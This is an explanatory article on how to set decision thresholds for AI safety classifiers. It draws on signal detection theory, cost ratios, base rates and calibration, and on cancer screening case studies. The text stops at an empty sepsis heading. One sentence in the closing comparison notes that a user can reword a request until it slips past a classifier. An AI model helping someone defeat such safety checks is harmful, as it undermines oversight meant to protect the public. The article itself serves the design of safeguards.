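# Setting Decision Thresholds for AI Safety Classifiers

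## How a decision threshold is chosen

A safety classifier estimates how likely an item is to be harmful. The item may be a web page, a message to a chatbot or a command that another program is about to run. The classifier gives each item a score, which is higher for items more likely to be harmful. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it and lets the rest through. The same classifier can flag nearly every item or almost none, depending on the threshold.

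Each decision has one of four outcomes. If the item is harmful, flagging it is a hit and letting it through is a miss (a false negative). If the item is harmless, flagging it is a false alarm (a false positive) and letting it through is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the system flags, and the miss rate is one minus the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags. The base rate is how common harm is before any screening. The hit, miss and false-alarm rates don't depend on the base rate, because each is calculated from only harmful or only harmless items. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends heavily on it.

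Companies that build large language models use classifiers of this kind at several stages. Before training, a classifier can drop documents from the training data. Once the model is in use, a classifier can block requests. When the model works as an agent, running commands or sending messages on its own, a classifier can stop an action before it takes effect. The consequences of an error differ widely between these uses. Losing one harmless document among billions matters little, though losing a whole subject's worth may matter more. Blocking a legitimate question annoys the person who asked it. Stopping a harmless action can stall an hour of work, and missing a harmful one can let the agent delete a database. So there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit all of these uses, even for the same classifier.

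### Two curves and a cut

The usual framework for choosing a threshold is signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the late 1940s and the 1950s. In its simplest version, the scores of harmless and harmful items form two bell curves of equal width on the same axis, with the harmful curve further to the right. If the curves did not overlap, any threshold in the gap between them would separate harmful items from harmless ones perfectly.

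A safety classifier's scores for harmful and harmless content nearly always overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this kind of overlap with eye pressure, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In its diagram, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at every reading of 30 or more will miss the diseased eyes below 30 and misdiagnose the healthy eyes at or above it. Lowering the threshold to 20 finds more glaucoma but also misdiagnoses more healthy people, and no threshold avoids both errors.

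How far apart the curves lie is one fact about such a system, and where the cut falls is another. Signal detection theory has a measure for the distance, written d′ ("dee-prime"): the gap between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It follows from any pair of observed rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. A classifier with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score cannot separate the two classes.

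The measure d′ helps distinguish a better classifier from one that simply flags more cases. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography in which one radiologist's threshold produces 80% hits and 20% false alarms, and a more lenient one produces 95% hits and 50% false alarms. The lenient threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers, but d′ is about 1.7 for the first pair and 1.6 for the second, so diagnostic ability is practically the same at both thresholds.

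The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold of one classifier. It starts at the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the system flags nothing, and rises to the upper right, where the system flags everything. Each point on the curve is called an operating point. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but only a better classifier raises the curve itself. A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is 50% for guessing and about 92% when d′ is 2. Unlike d′, the ROC curve does not assume that scores have bell-shaped distributions, and the distributions for real classifiers are often far from bell-shaped.

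One property of the curve does a lot of work below. Suppose the threshold drops by a hair. The system picks up a few more hits, in proportion to the height of the harmful curve at that score, and a few more false alarms, in proportion to the height of the harmless curve there. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is therefore the ratio of the two heights:

$$\frac{dH}{dF} = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = L(x)$$

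where $x$ is the score at the threshold, $f_1$ is the curve for harmful items and $f_0$ the curve for harmless ones. The quantity $L$ is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this score is if the item is harmful than if it is harmless. In the glaucoma diagram the diseased curve is about twice as high as the healthy one at a pressure of 30, so a reading of exactly 30 has a likelihood ratio of 2.

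### What the two errors cost

Nothing so far picks out one point on the curve. For that, somebody has to put a price on the errors. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm, in whatever unit, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Take a single item, and let $p$ be the probability that it is harmful, given its score. Letting it through costs $p\,C_M$ on average. Flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

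$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} \le p\,C_M \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

Under the cost rule, the threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, it is 1/101, just under 1%, so it is right to flag items that are 99% likely to be innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

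The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man whose threshold for having a prostate biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. A man with a 50% threshold would be treating them as equally bad, which Vickers and colleagues think few men would do.

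Yet much of machine learning assumes by default that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) and so implicitly set the threshold at a probability of 0.5. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was still the most common measure for two-way classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. Accuracy is nearly useless as a guide when harm is rare. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a system that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate.

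The base rate does not appear in the cost rule, which can look like a mistake. It is there, hidden inside $p$. To bring it out, write $\pi$ for the base rate and use Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds it is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,L$$

The odds that an item is harmful, once its score is in, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. The cost rule in terms of odds is $p/(1-p) \ge C_{FA}/C_M$. Putting the two together, the system should flag when

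$$L \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

The same expression comes out of the ROC curve. The average cost per item at an operating point is $\pi(1-H)\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,F\,C_{FA}$, the misses plus the false alarms, each at its price. Moving along the curve until this stops falling means setting its derivative with respect to $F$ to zero:

$$-\pi\,C_M\,\frac{dH}{dF} + (1-\pi)\,C_{FA} = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{dH}{dF} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

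The left side is the slope of the curve, which is the likelihood ratio at the threshold. So the best operating point is where the slope equals the right side. When harm is rare or false alarms are a serious problem, the right side is large, and the best point is on the steep lower-left part of the curve, where the system flags very little.

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version of this formula, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954, that includes the benefits of correct decisions. It replaces $C_{FA}$ with the cost of a false alarm plus the benefit of correctly passing a harmless item, and $C_M$ with the cost of a miss plus the benefit of correctly flagging a harmful one. The extra terms are useful when a flag only sends the item to a human reader. Reading takes the same time whether or not the item is harmful, so a correct flag has a cost too. If each reading costs $r$ and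 the reader always recognises harm, the threshold becomes $r/C_M$.

Elkan warns against measuring such costs from different baselines. In the cost table for one well-known loan dataset, refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, for the lost profit. But the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The profit from a good customer belongs in the table once, as a benefit of lending. Counting it as a penalty for refusing and omitting it elsewhere makes the totals inconsistent.

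### Scores that mean what they say

The cost rule compares $p$ with a number, and in practice the classifier's score is the only available estimate of $p$. The score works for this purpose if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often items with that score are harmful. For example, about 80% of items scored 0.8 and about 1% of items scored 0.01 should be harmful. Flores and colleagues explain that with a calibrated score, the best threshold is the relative cost of a false alarm, so it can be set without drawing a curve.

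A classifier can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A program that gives every item the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any item from any other. Conversely, squaring all of a calibrated classifier's scores makes it miscalibrated but keeps the items in the same order, so the ROC curve and the area under it do not change. An item with a 10% chance of being harmful now scores 0.01. Suppose a team believes a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and so sets its threshold at 0.01. It will now flag only items with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, in effect treating a miss as only nine times as bad as a false alarm.

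According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and long-popular type, usually rank examples correctly but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. Elkan recommends finding by experiment the raw score that corresponds to the desired probability and using that score as the threshold. Flores and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this amounts to recalibrating the classifier and then applying the cost rule. An uncalibrated score is therefore still usable if there are enough labelled examples to find the right threshold.

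Safety classifiers may have too few labelled harmful items for reliable calibration near the threshold. A high cost ratio puts the threshold at a probability of 1% or lower, where few labelled items are harmful. A thousand labelled items with a score of 0.01 should contain only about ten harmful ones, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from, say, 0.7% with any confidence. Calibration also holds only for a given base rate, though Elkan derives a formula for correcting the scores when only the base rate has changed.

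### A worked example

Suppose that a good but not excellent classifier has a d′ of 2, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio at score $x$ is then $e^{2x-2}$, and the threshold is the score at which this equals the ratio required by the cost rule.

| Base rate | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio required | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
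|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.05% |

At a base rate of 1%, harmless items outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, but a missed harmful item counts as much as 100 false alarms, so the two factors almost cancel. The required likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which puts the threshold where the curves cross, halfway between the peaks. In a million items, 10,000 are harmful, and the system catches about 8,400 of them. It also flags about 158,000 harmless items, so only one flagged item in twenty is harmful. This is still the best available threshold. Measured in false alarms, its errors add up to about 316,000, compared with 1,000,000 for flagging nothing and 990,000 for flagging everything.

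If harm becomes a hundred times rarer and nothing else changes, the best threshold rises from a score of 1.0 to 3.3, well above the score of a typical harmful item. The system then catches only about 10 of the 100 harmful items in a million, even though a miss is still a hundred times worse than a false alarm.

For example, an item with a score of 2, at the peak of the harmful curve, has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. Starting from odds of 1 in 10,000, that raises the probability of harm to about 0.07%. The cost rule still requires roughly 1%, because the cost ratio has not changed. A score of 2 is therefore much too weak as evidence, though it was ample when one item in 100 was harmful.

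Keeping the old threshold would catch about 75 more harmful items per million than the best threshold, but it would also raise some 160,000 false alarms, and the total cost would be about sixteen times that of having no classifier. Even the best threshold lowers the total cost by only about 5% compared with flagging nothing, so a classifier with a d′ of 2 is barely worth using when harm is this rare and the cost ratio is 100.

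The last row of the table is the exception because it treats a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which returns the threshold to its earlier value, with 84% hits. The threshold depends on the odds of harm multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. People often disagree about thresholds for very rare disasters because one is thinking of the rarity and another of the severity, though neither says so. Both may be reasoning correctly from only one of the two factors. Choosing the low threshold means accepting its precision, here about one real case in every 1,900 flags.

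### Why the base rate surprises people

Taking "99% accurate" to mean that a positive result has a 99% chance of being true is a well-documented mistake. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive. Axelsson admits to having found this surprising too.

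The paper then applies this to software that monitors computer logs for break-ins, which is very similar in structure to a classifier monitoring an AI system's traffic. Axelsson imagines a small site that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each appearing in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are genuine. If the hit rate falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. The paper concludes that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector much more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times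 too high.

Axelsson says the site is invented and its base rate is a guess. The exact percentages matter less than how lopsided the formula is, and real cases can be more extreme. Swets and colleagues mention a detector for plastic explosives in luggage with 95% hits and 5% false alarms. By one estimate, it would have produced five million false alarms for each bomb it found, which implies roughly one bomb in every hundred million bags.

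Under the cost rule, low precision does not matter in itself, because the rule already gives weight to every false alarm. The best threshold in the last row of the table has a precision of only 0.05%. Axelsson would reply that this weight is not constant. One security officer has to read the alarms, probably alongside other duties, and research on plant operators suggests that people lose faith in a device when half of its alarms are false, and then ignore the true ones as well. Aviation has had the same trouble. According to Swets and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices in airliners to be shut off because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly.

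The cost rule treats each item separately, which is wrong if every additional alarm makes the others less likely to get attention. The cost of a false alarm then grows with the number of alarms, and the best threshold is higher than the simple formula gives. Flores and colleagues similarly distinguish independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota. If reviewers can handle only 200 flags a day, the sensible policy is to send them the 200 highest-scoring items, which sets the threshold at the score of the 200th item. Automatic blocks that no human reads have no such limit, though users who meet too many of them may go elsewhere. Another option is to run a cheap, sensitive test first and a more exact one on the items it flags, so that few false alarms reach a person.

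### When nobody can price a miss

Sometimes it is hard even to guess how much worse one type of error is than the other. For example, some people would say that one answer that helps somebody make a nerve agent is as bad as refusing a thousand harmless chemistry questions, and others would say a billion. These two ratios lead to very different thresholds.

An older approach, proposed in 1933 by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, avoids the question by fixing a ceiling for one kind of error and then making the other as small as possible. They proved that, among all rules that keep the false-alarm rate at or below a given ceiling, the rule that flags the items with the largest likelihood ratios has the highest hit rate. The Neyman-Pearson approach therefore uses a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, as the cost rule does, and differs only in how the cutoff is chosen. Swets and colleagues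 describe it as suitable when people can say that a false-alarm rate of, for instance, 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

With the classifier from the worked example, a ceiling of 1% on false alarms puts the threshold at a score of 2.33 and gives a hit rate of 37%. If the ceiling is on misses instead, and the system may miss no more than 5% of harmful items, the threshold drops to 0.36 and the false-alarm rate rises to 36%. A 1% ceiling on misses raises the false-alarm rate to 63%, at which point many people would decide they need a better classifier.

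Choosing a threshold by capping one error rate requires only a way to rank items and a sample on which to measure that error, not a base rate or a calibrated score. A cap on false alarms is easy to check because harmless items are plentiful, although a very low cap takes a large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, ten thousand harmless items will yield only about five false alarms. A cap on misses is harder to check because it requires a representative sample of harmful items, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. For rare harms, such a sample may not exist, and a measured miss rate of 5% may apply only to the easy cases.

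Any threshold, however it was chosen, implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is. Solving the formula for the best slope gives that ratio. For the classifier above, a 1% ceiling on false alarms is the best choice if a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 1%, or about 700 times as bad at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who keeps the ceiling fixed while the base rate changes is therefore changing the implied ratio without having discussed it. This seems worth checking in any system advertised as having a constant false-alarm rate.

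Each method therefore requires some judgement. Under the cost rule, people have to set the cost ratio and, if they work from likelihood ratios, estimate the base rate. Under Neyman-Pearson, they have to choose which error to cap and at what level, which is often a round number. A team that cannot agree on a single cost ratio may still agree that a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold between 5% and 20%. Flores and colleagues propose comparing classifiers by their average excess cost over such an interval. This helps the team choose a classifier, but they still have to choose a threshold within the interval.

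### Choosing in the open

One of the main complaints in Swets and colleagues' report was that important tests had thresholds with no stated reasons. Their chief example is the blood test for HIV. Each manufacturer set its own test's threshold, and they could find no published rationale for any of them. Two of the tests had the same underlying accuracy but different thresholds. One found 95% of infections with a false alarm rate of 17%, and the other found 92% with a rate of 5%. Regulators had approved both for the same uses.

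The manufacturers had chosen these thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm has very different consequences. They also stayed the same across populations in which the estimated number of infected people per 100,000 ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the weight given to each kind of error is held constant, the required likelihood ratio falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 over that range.

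When no threshold is set, people use their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens, some with cracks, to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with an electrical method. On a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate, the technicians' results covered almost the whole area, with false-alarm rates from zero to nearly 100%. Some of that spread came from skill, which differed greatly between bases, but much of it arose because nobody had told the technicians how sure they should be before reporting a crack.

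One objection to doing this explicitly is that writing down that one missed case equals a hundred false alarms invites people to attack the number. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people it would confine to prevent the release of one violent patient. They answer that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", so a threshold chosen without stating the number still implies one, and a stated number can at least be corrected. This argument is sound, but it does not make the number easier to find, and people may defer too much to a precise ratio that somebody invented to complete a formula.

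Someone offered a drug company software that physicians could use to set a suitable threshold on the HIV tests for their own patients, but the company declined. By then, commercial weather forecasters had been setting thresholds with the same formula for about fifteen years.

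## How bowel cancer screening sets its threshold

Unlike the makers of those HIV tests, bowel cancer screening programmes publish their thresholds and the reasons for them. Most use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram (µg/g). Tumours and large polyps (growths on the bowel lining) tend to bleed a little, but so do harmless conditions such as piles. People take the sample at home and post it to a laboratory. If the result reaches the threshold (which doctors call the cut-off), the programme offers a colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and can remove polyps during the procedure.

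| Programme | Threshold (µg/g) | Ages and interval |
|---|---|---|
| England | 120, falling to 80 by March 2028 | 50 to 74, every two years |
| Scotland | 80 | 50 to 74, every two years |
| Netherlands | 47 | 55 to 75, every two years |
| Kaiser Permanente, United States | 20 | every year |

Scotland has used 80 from the start, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). The United States has no national programme, so the table gives a figure that Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare organisation, has used for its own members. Elsewhere in Europe, *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* (2026) gives thresholds of 15 for the Czech Republic, 20 for Denmark and 30 for France.

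The main reason for the spread is the supply of colonoscopies. *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test* (Whyte and Sun, 2025) reports that the UK committee wants England to lower its threshold to 20 and that ministers have agreed. England is stopping at 80 for now because its clinics could not examine everyone above 20. An earlier modelling study, *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening*, assumed a limit of 50,000 screening colonoscopies a year in England. Under that limit, the 20 most cost-effective strategies had thresholds between 127 and 166. The limit works like the fixed quota in the previous section, but it applies to endoscopists instead of reviewers.

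### The Dutch change of 2014

The Dutch programme began in 2014 with a threshold of 15, after years of pilot studies. The government planned to phase in age groups over five years so that colonoscopy capacity could grow. A national database reported results every week, and within months they were far from those planned. *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures below. The observed figures are adjusted for age, and an advanced adenoma is a polyp that is large or looks abnormal under the microscope.

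| | Expected at 15 | First half of 2014, at 15 | Second half of 2014, at 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at or above the threshold | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Precision (cancer or advanced adenoma) | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 people tested | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |

More people also took part than expected, 71% instead of 60%. Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar (2014) calculated that the number of colonoscopies required in 2014 had risen from 28,000 to 64,000. Waiting times exceeded the three-week target, and the country had no spare capacity. Analysts compared three ways of cutting demand: raising the threshold, postponing some age groups and leaving out the oldest people. Raising the threshold reduced the number of prevented deaths the least, so RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, raised it to 47 mid-year.

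Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues offer several explanations for the surplus of positive tests. The first people invited were older than the population the programme would eventually cover, and blood in the stool is more common with age. The programme had also bought a different brand of test from the one used in the pilots, through a compulsory public tender. A later trial found that the two brands performed equally well, but both now gave more positives than before, perhaps because the manufacturers had changed the fluid that preserves the sample. If so, a reading of 15 no longer meant the same as it had in the pilots. The results at 47 are close to what the planners had expected at 15, so raising the threshold largely restored the planned operating point.

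The researchers re-scored the people tested in the first half of the year using a threshold of 47. The higher threshold would have produced 41% fewer positive tests, but the programme would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas it found.

Screening catches some of these misses two years later, when people are tested again. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) compared people whose first test had a threshold of 15 with people whose first test had a threshold of 47. Everyone's second test used 47. The first round found 11.8 fewer cancers and advanced adenomas per 1,000 people at 47 than at 15. After two rounds, the gap between the groups had shrunk to 7.0, and the totals for cancers alone did not differ significantly. But a cancer missed in the first round may have reached a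 later stage by the second, and people aged 75 and 76 in 2014 were too old to get a second invitation.

The second round also showed how much information a single threshold discards. People whose first result was between 15 and 47 made up only 3% of those who returned, but 28% of those found to have a cancer or advanced adenoma. Kooyker and colleagues suggest retesting people in this range sooner, and testing people with no detectable blood less often.

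The threshold has stayed at 47, but disease has become rarer among those tested because earlier rounds removed many growths and the programme now includes people in their fifties. RIVM's *Bevolkingsonderzoek Darmkanker* (2025) reports that only 4.5% of tests were positive in 2024, and that precision was 31.4% even though RIVM now counts an additional type of polyp as a hit.

### Finding out about misses

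Precision was available within weeks in 2014 because everyone who has a colonoscopy has first had a positive test. The hit rate was not available that soon. If a programme calculated it only from people with colonoscopy results, it would get 100% at any threshold, because none of the people it had missed would be in the data. This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when the result of a first test determines who gets the definitive one.

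Screening programmes estimate how many cancers they miss by counting interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a negative test and before the next invitation. In *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer after negative result*, Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues (2019) matched the 2014 screening records to the national cancer registry. They found 544 interval cancers among about 485,000 people with negative tests. The age-adjusted rate was 9.5 per 10,000 people at the threshold of 15 and 13.8 at 47. The estimated hit rate, which is the number of cancers found by screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, was 90.5% at 15 and 82.9% at 47.

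These hit rates are probably too high, because some missed cancers take longer than two years to cause symptoms and some patients die of other causes first. Some cancers may also be wrongly counted as missed, since one that appears after 18 months may still have been a polyp on the day of the test. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues cite a review of studies in which everybody had a colonoscopy whatever their FIT result, and the hit rate for cancer in those studies was 71%. The re-scoring exercise also suggests that the count of missed cancers is incomplete, because losing 132 of 911 detected cancers should have lowered the hit rate from 90.5% to about 77%, not 83%.

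The first round of screening also makes the test look better than later rounds do. It picks up cancers that have been building up for years, whereas the number of interval cancers stays about the same from round to round. At Kaiser Permanente, the estimated hit rate was 85% in the first round and then fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. No such estimate exists for adenomas, because they rarely cause symptoms and the registry does not record them.

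A programme can work out from its own records what a higher threshold would have missed, as the Dutch did, because everyone above the old threshold was due a colonoscopy. It can't work out what a lower threshold would have caught, because the people who would be newly flagged have never had a follow-up colonoscopy.

### England lowers its threshold

England had this problem when it decided to go from 120 to 80. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) puts the effect at 35% more screening colonoscopies, with about 3 in 100 participants needing further tests instead of 2. Whyte and Sun's model, which the health department commissioned, gives these yearly totals:

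| Threshold | People attending follow-up | Cancers found | Bleeds and perforations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 78,522 | 6,292 | 133 |
| 80 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 182 |
| 20 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 511 |

About 8% of the people who attend follow-up have cancer at a threshold of 120, compared with 6.5% at 80. The decision should rest on the people added by the lower threshold rather than on these averages. Lowering it to 80 brings in about 28,300 more people a year, of whom 663, or 2.3%, have cancer. It also finds an estimated 2,017 more high-risk polyps, but causes about 49 more bleeds and perforations, one for every 13 or 14 extra cancers found. If injuries were the only drawback of false alarms, 120 would be hard to defend. England chose it mainly because the number of colonoscopies it can perform is limited.

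The model predicts that the lower threshold would reduce deaths gradually, with 867 fewer bowel cancer deaths a year after 25 years, largely because doctors would have removed polyps before they turned into cancer.

The forecast number of colonoscopies is much more certain than the number of cancers, because it is based on the blood levels of nearly five million people tested in 2023. Nobody had followed up people below 120, so Whyte and Sun took the relative hit rates for cancer from an earlier pilot study that had found 73 cancers at a threshold of 20. They estimated by interpolation that 42 of these were at or above 80 and 38 at or above 120, so the forecast of 11% more cancers is based on a difference of four cases. In the model, the extra people between 40 and 60 are also several times as likely to have cancer as those between 60 and 80. This is probably chance, since more blood means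 more risk. Early results are in the expected direction. Eight services that switched first found over 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps.

Changing the threshold is not always the best way to improve a screening programme. Homan, van Wifferen and colleagues (2026) simulated 6,884 versions of the Dutch programme in *Optimalisatie van het Nederlandse Bevolkingsonderzoek naar Darmkanker*. Changing only the threshold made little difference, while starting screening at age 50 instead of 55 brought substantial health gains and could save money. If colonoscopy capacity can grow by no more than 5%, only one version improves health, saves money and needs fewer colonoscopies. It uses a threshold of 80 and tests people aged 50 to 80, giving up some sensitivity on each test to test more people.

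### Net benefit

To compare two thresholds on one scale, medical researchers often use net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It starts from a risk threshold, $p_t$, the probability of disease at which having a colonoscopy and not having one seem equally good. For $n$ people tested,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

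The last factor is the odds at the risk threshold. Under the cost rule, these odds equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. At a risk threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine needless colonoscopies cancel out the benefit of one hit.

The Dutch re-scoring supplies the numbers for an example, because it applies both thresholds to the same people. Count a cancer or an advanced adenoma as a hit. For every 1,000 people tested, a threshold of 15 gave about 40 hits and 57 colonoscopies that found neither. A threshold of 47 would have given about 29 of each. With a risk threshold of 10%, the net benefit per 1,000 people is

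$$40 - \tfrac{57}{9} \approx 34 \quad\text{at 15, and}\quad 29 - \tfrac{29}{9} \approx 26 \quad\text{at 47}$$

so the lower threshold is better by the equivalent of eight hits with no false alarms. Someone who dislikes colonoscopies enough to have a risk threshold of 40% would multiply the false alarms by two-thirds instead of one-ninth. The results are then about 2 and 10, and 47 is better. The two thresholds break even at a risk just under 30%.

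That seems to make a strong case for 15, since few people would refuse a colonoscopy at a 25% risk of a serious finding. But the case depends heavily on what counts as a hit. If only cancers count, the lower threshold takes about 39 extra colonoscopies to find one extra cancer, and the break-even risk drops to 2.6%. So most of the disagreement between 15 and 47 is about how much removing a polyp is worth. The calculation also assumes that everyone who needs a colonoscopy can get one. When clinics are full, a false alarm delays somebody else's diagnosis as well as causing the patient discomfort.

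### Finds that do no good

According to RIVM's factsheet, only a small share of polyps ever grow into cancer. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, but many of them would never have caused symptoms or death either, particularly in people of 75. Detecting such harmless disease is called overdiagnosis. It counts as a hit in a table of hits and false alarms, so a lower threshold can look better than it is. An overdiagnosed patient gains nothing from a procedure that carries some risk, and may need repeat colonoscopies for years. In the Dutch programme in 2024, 83 of 57,825 colonoscopies led to severe complications and two to deaths. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because doctors remove the polyps and never see how they would have developed.

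Doctors have long known that screening can do harm. In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten principles for screening programmes, several of which bear on the threshold. Doctors should understand how the disease develops from its early stage and have an agreed policy on whom to treat. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. The cost of finding cases, including follow-up, should be in proportion to medical spending as a whole. By these standards, a programme should make sure it has enough colonoscopists before it sets the test's threshold.

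Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that capacity was not the only reason the Dutch raised the threshold from 15 to 47, since 15 was not producing the balance of benefit and harm that the national Health Council had recommended. The council's *Afkapwaarde in bevolkingsonderzoek darmkanker* (Gezondheidsraad, 2019) agrees that the balance at 15 was less favourable than the council had assumed in 2009. This is a fair defence of 47 as a long-term threshold, but a less convincing explanation of the timing. Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar estimate that the unexpected demand came with about 300 additional prevented deaths a year, so a country with spare clinic capacity might well have accepted the extra false alarms.

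### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tumours do not adapt to the test, so RIVM can publish its threshold without affecting how much they bleed. Someone seeking a harmful answer from a chatbot, however, can reword the request until it gets past the classifier.

Follow-up is also much more informative in medicine. A colonoscopy and a pathologist's report usually settle whether a person has cancer. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* (2025) notes that cancers also appear after a colonoscopy, and that growths the doctor overlooked account for 60% to 80% of these. But a colonoscopy still examines the bowel itself. A reviewer who checks a flagged question about toxins usually has only the text that the classifier had, and either a student or a poisoner could have written the same words.

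Missed cancers also eventually make people ill and are recorded in a registry, but no registry records what people did with an answer that a chatbot should have refused to give. The nearest substitute is to review a random sample of the items the classifier let through, which is like offering colonoscopies to some of the people who tested negative. This is slow when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read more than 10,000 unflagged items, on average, to find a single miss.

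## What happened to hospital sepsis alerts at a fixed threshold

In spring 2020, American hospitals had a surge of alerts from a computer program that looks for sepsis. They had no quick way to check whether the alerts were right, whereas the managers of the Dutch bowel programme, which had also produced too many positive tests, could see from the colonoscopies how many of those people were ill.

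Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to an infection, which damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version converts a weighted sum of items in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. According to MedCity News (2021), the program recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. The University of Michigan used a threshold of 6.

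### A weak score to begin with

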